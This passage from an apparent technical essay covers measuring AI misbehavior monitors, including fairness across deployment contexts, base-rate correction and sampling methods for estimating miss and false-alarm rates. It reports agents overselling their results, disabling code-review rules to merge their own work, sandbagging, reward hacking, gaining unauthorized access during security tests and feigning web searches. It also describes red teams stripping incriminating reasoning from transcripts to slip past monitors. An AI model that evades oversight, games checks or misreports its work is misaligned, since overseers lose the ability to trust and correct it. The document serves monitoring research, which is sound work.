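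Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, cites that view but limits her own concern to disparities between protected groups. She argues that fairness mostly concerns how people act on a score, while equal precision concerns what they should believe about it. How they act depends on how they weigh false alarms against misses. Airport screeners accept many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts, following Blackstone's maxim, would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. Using the courts' balance for white people and the airport's for Black people would be unfair. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the miss rate across groups and treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness.

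Hellman concedes that the ratio also depends on how much evidence there is against each group's members, so unequal ratios do not prove unequal weighing. In the example of the two services, the ratio is about 100 times as high for security research as for general chat, even though the operator weighed errors identically. Base rates differ so much between AI contexts that ratios would be unequal almost everywhere, so this warning sign would be of little use for judging any particular context.

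Hellman's reasons for heeding the warning are more useful. The data may be wrong in a way that counts against a group, as arrest records may be. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If poor schools led some people to drop out, and a court counts that against them, the court adds a second injustice to the first, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Either possibility justifies spending money on better data and hesitating before using the existing data.

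Hedden's critics have a related worry, that his example of coins and rooms leaves out too much. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, while predictions about a person usually rest on data about other people. Fairness may require more of such predictions. The objection also applies to most monitors, since they are trained or tuned on other people's cases.

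Two other proposals weaken calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Eva asks for "base rate tracking", which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. Calibration guarantees base rate tracking, but a monitor can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. In context A, for example, it could score all misbehavior at zero and all benign cases at 2.04%, and the average would still be 2%, the base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weaker form of calibration still conflicts with equalized odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) offers another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that avoids the conflict.

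Beigang's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is more practical for monitors. It applies both equalized odds and equal precision to matched pairs of people who are alike in everything except group membership. For race and sex, critics doubt that such pairs exist, because a person's schooling or income may be part of what belonging to the group means. Matched pairs are easier to make for contexts, because an operator can run the same transcript through the monitor twice and change only the context label. If the verdict changes, the label caused the change. If it doesn't, differences in the cases probably explain the gap in FPRs.

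### Whether fairness requires calibration

Calibration survives Hedden's example, but it offers weak protection against unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighborhood. If Black and white applicants in each neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants from poorer areas. A monitor that gave every question about pathogens the same score, equal to their average risk, would also be calibrated across those questions while ignoring evidence that would clear a working biologist. And a monitor can be calibrated for a whole context but not for the groups within it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that no imperfect score is calibrated for every possible group, so the same score never means the same thing for all of them.

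Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that it sometimes is. They define unfairness as discrimination that makes members of a socially salient group, such as a sex or an ethnic group, worse off. In their first case, Ann and Bob use a recommender that scores how likely each is to enjoy a film. A good film is worth +1 and a bad one −1, so both watch anything scored above 50%. Only Ann's scores are calibrated, so Bob watches some films he doesn't enjoy and skips some he would have enjoyed. If the recommender treats all men this way, it discriminates against them.

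Equal error rates would not fix this. Two groups could get the same number of bad recommendations, yet one could lose more, because recommending a film with a 10% chance of pleasing the viewer causes an average loss of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a film with a 40% chance.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides on parole. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge uses different cutoffs for men and women to equalize the error rates. A verdict of "high risk" then means something different for men than for women, but harmless prisoners of each sex suffer equally on average, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

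This second case threatens calibration less than it seems to, because the judge starts from calibrated scores and only the verdicts end up uncalibrated. Long worries about the scores. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, judges who don't know this will unintentionally apply a stricter standard to Black defendants. An operator can avoid that problem by calibrating the scores and then arguing openly about thresholds.

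Both cases have counterparts in monitoring. A business that receives scores for its own AI agents is in Bob's position, and is directly harmed if those scores are less well calibrated than another customer's. A user whom the operator restricts is more like the prisoner, who mainly cares about the rate of wrong decisions. The result for the judge depends on averaging harm only over people who would not reoffend, and averaging over everyone in the group gives a different condition. Which average is used hardly matters for monitors, because benign cases make up 98% of context A and 99.9% of context B.

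### From defendants to monitored traffic

Deployment contexts, unlike the groups of people in the court debate, have no claim to fair treatment themselves. When a monitor wrongly flags an internal coding agent, it usually wastes an engineer's or reviewer's time. Leaving aside whether AI models have interests, nobody there is in the position of an innocent defendant, so nobody can object that unequal error rates are unfair to them, and the single standard is clearly the better choice. In a public service, wrong flags affect users, who can make that objection.

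The error-rate argument is stronger for users than for defendants in one respect. COMPAS predicts what people will do, so at the time of the decision nobody has yet reoffended or failed to. Hellman notes that the idea of an error is less clear when a score predicts the future. A monitor judges a current or past conversation, so each user is already innocent or not, and the FPR is the share of innocent users whom the operator wrongly treats as suspects. Long could still reply that the operator doesn't know which users are innocent.

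The monitor also checks the same users repeatedly. A researcher who has 100 benign conversations a year can expect about four false flags a year in the security service, compared with about one every twelve years in general chat. Long grants that each false positive may do more harm where false positives are common, and that this extra harm would justify a higher threshold. So even on the single-standard view, the operator should count the burden of repeated false flags.

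Whether a difference between contexts is unfair also depends on how far a context overlaps with a social group. Security researchers and biologists are occupations, and few people would compare their situation with that of Black defendants. Hellman's worry about compounding injustice hardly applies to them, though a wrongful restriction can still stop their work. Speakers of a particular language, by contrast, may have less power to complain, and the monitor may have been trained on less text in their language. Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford entry summarizes, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss to others. Such overlap therefore strengthens the argument that unequal error rates are unfair. It also gives the operator a reason to check error rates for groups within each context, since the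 context's average may hide a gap that hurts one language community.

Harm to third parties, however, favors the single threshold. That threshold is easiest to defend when a decision's harms and benefits fall on the same community, as Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose for much violent crime, but the victims of malware written through the security service are usually not among its users. If the operator cut that service's FPR to the level of general chat by flagging fewer conversations, it would spare about 3,900 benign ones and miss 980 more cases of misbehavior, and most of the resulting harm would fall on outsiders. Hellman would add that benefits to outsiders cannot make up for unfairness among the people scored. Protecting the public is a reason to flag risky conversations, but it doesn't excuse treating equally risky users differently.

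Corbett-Davies and Goel say designers of court tools have little room to change the distribution of risk, because policy sets the outcome and the available data limit the evidence. An AI operator has plenty of room to change the base rate, because it decides who gets access, which tools an agent can use and what the model refuses to do. A high base rate is partly the operator's own doing, so it is a weaker excuse for a high FPR. This supports the view that unequal error rates are unfair, but it also supports Hedden's advice to fix injustice outside the predictor where possible. Hedden compares this to a city cutting low earners' taxes when it introduces a congestion charge, instead of complicating the charge with exemptions.

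Operators mostly don't know the true labels. ProPublica could look up arrests, though these are an imperfect record of crime. An operator knows mainly about the cases it has investigated, and it investigates what the monitor flags. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same loop in policing, where officers record more crime in the places they already patrol. A context with many reviewers can end up with a high estimated base rate, which raises its scores and sends it more reviewers. This weakens the single standard most, because the case for its fairness depends on accurate risk estimates. Miss rates are equally hard to know, but the FPR is easier to estimate roughly, because where misbehavior is rare it can't be much higher than the share of traffic flagged.

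Finally, monitored people and models can adapt to the monitor. Misusers may move to the context with the highest miss rate, and a score calibrated on last month's behavior may be miscalibrated for this month's. Both effects are security reasons to make miss rates more equal, but they don't give innocent users a new claim to equal FPRs.

### A test for gaps between contexts

Four questions separate the gaps that raise a question of fairness from those that concern only measurement or cost:

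1. Who bears the errors? If wrong flags cost only the operator's time and misses harm only the operator, the gap is a cost question.
2. Does the same record get the same verdict in both contexts? If it does, the gap probably comes from the case mix, and the operator should report it as such. If it doesn't, the operator owes affected users a reason, such as a real difference in permissions or in the harm a miss would do.
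3. Does the context, or a part of it, coincide with a group that has little power to object or a history of mistreatment? If so, even an explained gap deserves a check of the labels and of how well the monitor works for that group.
4. Could the operator narrow the gap at reasonable cost, with better evidence or different access rules? If it could and doesn't, people who bear the errors have a fair complaint even if the thresholds are equal.

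If a monitor flags 5% of benign runs by one internal agent and 1% by another, and the only result is extra reading for the reviewers, the difference is not a fairness problem. In the two chat services, the 50-fold gap in false positive rates comes from the mix of cases, so it does not show unequal treatment. The researchers' four false flags a year are still a burden that the operator must weigh when setting the threshold. If a monitor flags a harmless question in Portuguese but passes the same question in English, the operator has a fairness problem, even if the two languages have identical false positive rates overall.

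## Dividing traffic into contexts and estimating how often misbehavior occurs

To compare a monitor across contexts, an operator needs the base rate in each one. That rate depends partly on how the operator defines a case, misbehavior, and the boundaries between contexts. Even with these definitions fixed, the share of cases the monitor flags can be a very poor estimate of the base rate, and correcting that share for the monitor's errors works only where misbehavior is fairly common.

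### Units, definitions and boundaries

Suppose 0.1% of a coding agent's actions are misbehavior and each session has 100 actions. If actions are independent, the chance that a session contains no misbehavior is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, so 9.5% of sessions contain some. A user who runs 20 such sessions has an 86% chance of encountering misbehavior at least once.

Real actions are not independent, since an agent that disables one test will probably disable others. Only 0.1% of sessions would be bad if every bad session consisted entirely of misbehavior, but 10% would be if each contained exactly one bad action. An operator therefore can't reliably estimate the rate per session from the rate per action without also knowing how misbehavior clusters.

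The monitor's error rates also depend on the unit. If false alarms are independent, an FPR of 0.1% per action means about 9.5% of benign 100-action sessions contain a false flag. It is easy to mix units by mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that judge a transaction agent's conversations, estimates that true defect rates are three to six times those the judge reports. This estimate requires the judge's TPR per conversational turn, but the study measured it per failure pattern, so the paper calls the result an order-of-magnitude illustration.

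It usually makes sense to count the unit the operator acts on, such as sessions if reviewers read whole sessions, or users if the operator suspends accounts. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) count views on Pinterest because they want to know what users saw, so a violating post with a million views counts a million times.

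Merging contexts can hide large differences in their base rates. If an operator merges equal amounts of traffic from contexts A (base rate 2%) and C (0.001%), the merged base rate is about 1%, which is wrong for both. Narrower contexts reduce this problem but contain fewer cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator needs a random sample of about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of misbehavior, so twenty such contexts would need 60,000. Dobi and colleagues draw one sample from all traffic each day and record which segments each item belongs to, so they can later calculate a rate for any country or part of the site. This avoids drawing a new sample for each split, but small segments still get few cases.

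Base rates also change over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, so an estimate from three months ago could be badly out of date. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

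### Severe misbehavior in coding-agent sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organization Transluce, covers about 8,600 real coding agent sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce staff's own work. The study measures "overselling success," which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion," which means weakening a review or check without the user's permission.

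Claude Fable expanded a short description of each behavior into a detailed rubric, which the researchers revised by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe and compared the results with a small hand-labeled set. For every severe flag, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 was the judge.

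A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one example, an agent switched off the rule requiring code review before a merge into the main branch, merged its own work, and switched the rule back on.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
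| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Removing the severity cut-off makes the SWE-chat rate about 19 times as high for overselling and 8 times as high for evasion.

The gap between the two collections is too large to be due to chance. Transluce judged 3,671 of its own sessions for evasion, so a severe-case rate that rounds to 0.0% corresponds to at most one case. Assuming sessions are independent, so few cases would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 0.13%.

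Judge errors are harder to rule out. The judge flagged 0.7% of Transluce's sessions for evasion of any severity, so its FPR there cannot be much above 0.7%. The same FPR in SWE-chat would explain at most 0.7 of the 14.7 percentage points. Judge errors could account for the gap only if the judge raised false alarms far more often in SWE-chat or missed evasion far more often in Transluce's sessions. Readers can't check either possibility because the study doesn't report a TPR or FPR for either collection. The rubrics also require positive evidence of severity, and the skeptic reviewed only severe flags. Both choices reduce false alarms but risk more misses, so the severe rates could well be too low.

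The users and their projects also differed. An agent can't evade a review in a session that doesn't require one, and Transluce notes that many sessions don't. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe evasion cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. An operator needs the rate across all sessions to plan reviews, but would do better to count only sessions that had something to evade when judging how prone an agent is to evasion.

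Clustering of this kind also makes a rate less certain than it would be if the sessions were independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem when comparing reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It calculated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers, with all their comments, instead of individual pairs of comments. An operator could resample whole users in the same way.

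Transluce warns against using its data to compare models. The judge found overselling in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, but these samples are small, and people use different models for different tasks. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks. Similarly, a higher base rate in one context doesn't show that the agent there is worse behaved, since its tasks may offer more opportunities to misbehave.

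### Correcting the share of cases flagged

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, cautions that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent did anything wrong. The share of cases flagged is therefore not the base rate. It combines correct flags with false ones:

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

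This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

In context B, where one case in a thousand is misbehavior, the example monitor (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) flags 1.089% of cases. The correction gives (1.089 − 1.0)/(90 − 1), or 0.1%, which is right. But an operator has to estimate the FPR from labeled cases and may be slightly off. The next table shows the corrected base rate if the true FPR is 1.0% but the operator believes it is 0.9% or 1.1%:

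| Context | Share flagged | FPR taken as 0.9% | FPR taken as 1.0% | FPR taken as 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.78% | 2.11% | 2.00% | 1.89% |
| B | 1.089% | 0.21% | 0.10% | −0.01% |
| C | 1.0009% | 0.11% | 0.001% | −0.11% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the FPR hardly matters in A. In B, it either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, and in C it makes the estimate meaningless. Errors in the TPR matter much less. If the operator believed the TPR was 80% instead of 90%, the estimate for B would be 0.11%.

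A small percentage error in the FPR causes a percentage error in the estimated base rate that is about FPR/(share flagged − FPR) times as large. This factor is 0.6 in A, 11 in B and about 1,100 in C.

The correction works well for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned AI agents' add-on skills for security vulnerabilities and flagged 26.1% of them. With a TPR of 82.5% and an FPR of 5.8%, the corrected figure is 26.5%, and an FPR one percentage point higher would lower it only to 25.5%. For rare problems, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless near a prevalence of one in a thousand unless the FPR is almost zero.

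Software can hide this failure by replacing a negative estimate with zero, as the code in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does. A reader might find the zero reassuring. The code also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. Suppose the monitor has scored a million cases in B, but the operator estimated the error rates from 1,000 benign cases and 200 bad ones. The interval then runs from zero to about 0.7%, seven times the true rate. Scoring more traffic would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR estimate.

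The error rates must also be measured in the context where they are used. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model's answers. On a set of biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for the other, so a shared correction made the more accurate model look worse, with high confidence. An operator who measures an FPR on internal coding agents and uses it for public chat runs the same risk.

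Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR, because the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small. That check is necessary but not enough when misbehavior is rare. In context B, the difference is large (0.89), but the correction still fails because the FPR is ten times the base rate.

### When to sample directly

An operator can avoid the correction by having reviewers label a random sample of traffic and counting the misbehavior. Estimating the base rate in B to within 0.05 percentage points, half its value, with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 labels with a random sample, whereas the correction would require an FPR estimate from about 190,000 labeled benign cases. In A, the correction takes slightly fewer labels than a random sample to estimate the base rate to within half its value. It needs about 460 benign cases and a few dozen bad ones, compared with a random sample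 of about 750.

Prediction-powered inference uses both the monitor and the random sample. As *PERRY* (2025) explains, it takes the average prediction over all traffic and adds the average difference between the true labels and the predictions in the labeled sample. In B, the monitor flags 1.089% of traffic. If the flag rate in the labeled sample exceeded the true misbehavior rate by 0.989 percentage points, the estimate would be 0.1%. The method does not need an FPR from another dataset, but the basic version performs poorly for rare events. In B, the variance of its estimate is about ten times that of an estimate from the random sample alone, because the monitor's false flags add noise.

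A refined version, PPI++, weights the monitor's predictions to minimize the variance. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained reliable as judges got worse, while the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. With the best weight and plenty of unlabeled traffic, the example monitor would reduce the variance by 57% in A but only 7% in B. If the labeled sample is reasonably large, PPI++ can't do much worse than random sampling, but it does hardly any better where misbehavior is rare.

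The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore usable only under fairly narrow conditions. The operator needs error rates measured in the same context and for the same unit, and an FPR well below the share flagged. A reasonable limit is half the share flagged, where a 10% error in the FPR produces about a 10% error in the estimated base rate. Dobi and colleagues skip the correction until the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The correction is useful in A, where the FPR is 36% of the share flagged, but in B it is 92%, so the operator should sample directly.

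The monitor can still help decide which cases to label. Suppose the operator in B labels 3,500 flagged cases and 11,500 unflagged ones. Per million cases of traffic, each labeled flagged case represents about three flagged cases, and each labeled unflagged case represents about 86 unflagged ones. Reviewers would expect to find about 289 bad cases in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. Multiplying these counts by their weights gives an estimated misbehavior rate of about 0.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for a random sample of the same size.

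This is stratified sampling. Unlike the correction, it doesn't rely on the monitor's error rates. If the monitor misses more than the operator thinks, reviewers will find more misbehavior among the unflagged cases, and the estimate will rise. The operator must therefore sample the unflagged cases at random, even though reviewers will find almost nothing in them.

Pinterest uses a more gradual version, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the risk score less accurate widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased. Raising the score to the fourth power, which makes selection depend on it more heavily, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring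 items then had very large weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by dividing cases into strata and favoring the most informative cases within each, which guards against badly calibrated scores.

All these methods assume the labels are right. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a labeler with an FPR of 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate. They check their language-model labels against the majority verdict of three people. Even this check may not help when misbehavior is hard to recognize. The human auditors in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues wrongly flagged 35% of benign records, so a random sample they labeled would be almost useless for estimating a base rate of 1%, however large the sample.

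### Behaviors too rare to sample

An operator can put an upper limit on the base rate even when a random sample contains no misbehavior. If the rate is π, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper limit the rule of three. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same reasoning to samples of 100,000 conversations, where a behavior with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

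The rule assumes that reviewers recognize any misbehavior they see. If a judge with a TPR of 20% finds nothing, the limit is five times as high, 15/n. If the TPR is unknown, no limit can be calculated, which is why *Catching One in Five* argues that a judge's report of zero defects can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

In Context C, a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case would require about 300,000 perfectly labeled cases. Some failures matter even when they are much rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of a million would probably miss.

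Researchers have developed more efficient methods for estimating how often the model itself misbehaves, because they can run a model repeatedly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a dangerous response. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the model to periodically shift their sampling toward partly written responses that look likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises a severity threshold in steps, with about a tenth of samples passing each step, so five steps correspond to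 a probability of about one in 100,000. Its experiments concern overlong and repetitive responses, which are much easier to score than deception.

These methods estimate how a model behaves on a chosen set of prompts, so the prompts must resemble those in the context. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and have a new model write the next response. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in deployment, but they greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and measured it in 35.2. Most of that error probably came from differences between the simulated and real software environments.

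Predictions can be much less accurate when the prompts come from another context. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were typically within a factor of about three. For the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. An operator can't use any of these methods to estimate misuse by users, because it can rerun a model but not its users.

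## Measuring misses and false alarms in each context

A random sample of traffic can show how common misbehavior is, but it rarely contains enough misbehavior to measure how well a monitor catches it. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking flagged cases, and an operator can estimate the FPR by running the monitor on traffic that is almost all benign. The TPR is much harder to estimate because it depends on misbehavior that nobody has noticed.

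### Precision and the false-positive rate

To estimate precision in a context, reviewers label a random sample of the flags raised there. If they start with the highest-scoring flags instead, they will overestimate precision. In context B, the example monitor (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) has a precision of 8.3%, so a sample of 400 flags would include about 33 correct ones and give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. In context C, where one flag in 1,100 is correct, a sample of 400 would probably include no correct flags.

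The estimate also depends on whether reviewers can recognize misbehavior. If they call 30 of 100 flags misbehavior, 20 benign and 50 unclear, precision could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and reviewing more flags would not narrow that range.

The FPR is easier to estimate, because where misbehavior is rare it is close to the share of traffic flagged. In B that share is 1.09%, against a true FPR of 1%. In A the approximation fails, because the monitor flags 2.78% of cases and most of those flags are correct. An operator that has reviewed a sample of flags can remove the correct ones:

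FPR = share flagged × (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

For A, this gives 2.78% × 0.353 / 0.98, or 1%. A rough estimate of the base rate is enough, because using 1% or 4% instead of 2% changes the answer by at most about a fiftieth.

Developers have no live traffic before launch, so they test monitors on collected transcripts. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, built one such collection, MALT, from 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 of the runs were benign. METR presumes another 8,229 are benign because it neither detected nor induced misbehavior in them, but it did not review them all by hand and expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong.

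Even a 6% labeling error can greatly inflate the measured FPR. If the wrongly labeled runs all contain misbehavior, a monitor with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1% would flag about 6% of the presumed benign runs. Most of those flags would be correct, but the developer would record an FPR six times too high. METR reported its monitoring results only on reviewed runs, which avoids this problem but leaves far fewer benign runs. A monitor with an FPR of 0.09%, low enough for half its flags in B to be correct, would flag about one of the 1,014 reviewed runs, and a single flag is consistent with any FPR from almost zero to 0.55%.

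### The bias from checking only flagged cases

Operators mostly investigate what their monitors flag. If reviewers checked every flag in a million cases from B, they would find 900 cases of misbehavior and 9,990 false alarms. They would find no misses, because they would not have checked any unflagged cases. Calculating the TPR from only the flagged cases would therefore wrongly give 100%.

Checking a few unflagged cases doesn't remove this bias, which epidemiologists call verification bias, unless the operator also weights them. Suppose reviewers check every flag and a random 1% of the unflagged cases, and find 900 true positives among the flags and one miss in the sample. Pooling all the checked cases gives a TPR of 900/901, or 99.9%, and an FPR of about 50%, because the pool contains nearly as many false alarms as benign unflagged cases. Both figures are far too high. Each unflagged case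 in the sample represents 100 in the traffic, so the one miss represents 100 misses, and the TPR is 900/1,000, or 90%.

Misbehavior can also occur in traffic that nobody scanned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which staff came across a few weeks later while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The fourth incident was in that set, so reviewing the first scan's flags more carefully would not have revealed it.

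Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is weak evidence of a high TPR, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The designers of the search also already knew about all four, which weakens the evidence further.

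### The cost of finding misses

The direct way to count misses is to review a random sample of unflagged traffic. For the example monitor, the number of reviews depends heavily on the base rate:

| Context | Unflagged cases per miss | Reviews needed to expect three misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 490 | about 1,500 |
| B | about 9,900 | about 30,000 |
| C | about 990,000 | about 3 million |

Reviewing 30,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, and the resulting estimate is still imprecise. If reviewers in B found three misses, the 95% range for the TPR would be about 76% to 98%.

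Stratified sampling helps here, as it does with base rates, if reviewers check a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that, in a million cases from B, the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 70 of the 100 misses and the other 969,000 contain 30. The operator could review 5,000 cases from the high-scoring group and 25,000 from the rest. Reviewers would expect to find 17 or 18 misses in the high-scoring group, each representing four in the traffic, and about one in the rest, representing 39. The margin of error on the TPR would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 7. A random sample would need about 70,000 reviews to do as well.

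Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where the monitor made its worst mistakes. The 25,000 reviews of that group turn up little misbehavior, but an operator who skipped them would count only 70 misses and put the TPR at 93%. The operator would also never learn about any kind of misbehavior that the monitor consistently scores as harmless.

### Known and constructed misbehavior

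Because counting misses directly takes so much work, developers usually collect cases already known to be misbehavior and measure the fraction the monitor flags, which is its TPR on that collection. They can use cases that occurred naturally, put models in situations designed to elicit misbehavior, or instruct models to misbehave and then remove the instructions from the transcript. Whether the TPR applies to a deployment context depends on how closely the collection resembles the misbehavior there.

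Naturally occurring cases are the most realistic, but a test can include only the ones someone noticed. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that its employees had independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that this result reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose 30% of misbehavior is obvious, and the monitor catches all of it but only 40% of the rest. Its TPR is 58%, but a test on the cases employees noticed would give 100%.

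MALT contains both natural and instructed misbehavior. Its 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which agents tried to get around a task's constraints, were found through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then reviewed manually. A hack that produced a plausible score and used none of the keywords was less likely to be included. With only 103 cases, a TPR of 90% has a margin of error of about six points.

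METR looked for natural sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and found none, so it instructed models to sandbag or sabotage their tasks, producing 1,505 runs. All the sandbagging runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since other models followed the instructions less reliably. Claude often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to misbehave, so METR had another model delete those mentions. METR put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same editing to avoid creating a systematic difference between the groups. In a spot check of a hundred runs, it found no case where the editing model had changed a run that contained no such instructions.

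When METR fixed the FPR at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior. Access to the agent's reasoning helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's code, while sandbagging may leave no trace outside the reasoning. The TPR for sandbagging therefore depends on how openly the model writes about its plans, and METR warns that its instructed examples are often obvious. A real saboteur might write much less. METR considers strong results on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

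GovAI notes that later filters can discard a transcript the monitor has flagged before a person sees it. If a monitor flags 90% of constructed attacks and the filters keep 80% of those, only 72% of the attacks reach a reviewer.

### Unclear labels of intent

Measuring a TPR requires agreement on which cases are misbehavior, and many definitions of misbehavior depend on intent. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. If it first wrote that the test would expose a bug it wanted to hide, most reviewers would call the deletion deliberate. If it wrote nothing, the same deletion may have been an honest mistake by an agent that thought the test was obsolete.

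This creates a problem for red teams, which try to get misbehavior past a monitor to find its weaknesses. An obvious tactic is to remove the incriminating reasoning from a transcript. The monitor may then stop flagging the transcript, but reviewers may also stop agreeing that it shows misbehavior, so the team hasn't clearly demonstrated a miss. A monitor of intent often fails on the cases whose labels are most doubtful.

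Labels based on consequences are much more reliable, because a red team can check whether an agent copied a secret file to a public server, however innocent its reasoning looks. If the agent copied the file and the monitor didn't flag it, that counts as a miss. This definition excludes failed plans and lies that have no effect, but it makes the true positive rate (TPR) well defined.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoided judging intent in another way. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In their training data of 163,016 transcripts, a statement generally counted as false only if it contradicted something established earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, or in some cases a well-known fact. Taking Claude Fable 5's judgments as the truth, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Such a narrow definition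 makes labels reliable, but it excludes true statements that are misleading.

### How error rates change with the case mix

The calculations so far varied only the base rate, π. In practice, the TPR and FPR vary with the mix of cases in each context. A context's FPR is the average of the monitor's FPRs for each type of benign case, weighted by how common each type is there. Its TPR is the same kind of average over types of misbehavior.

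Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of easy benign cases and 5% of hard ones, such as a harmless request to analyze malware. It catches 95% of obvious misbehavior and 50% of subtle misbehavior. Two services use it:

| | Customer support | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, as a share of benign traffic | 2% | 40% |
| Obvious cases, as a share of misbehavior | 80% | 30% |
| FPR | 0.3% | 2.1% |
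| TPR | 86% | 64% |

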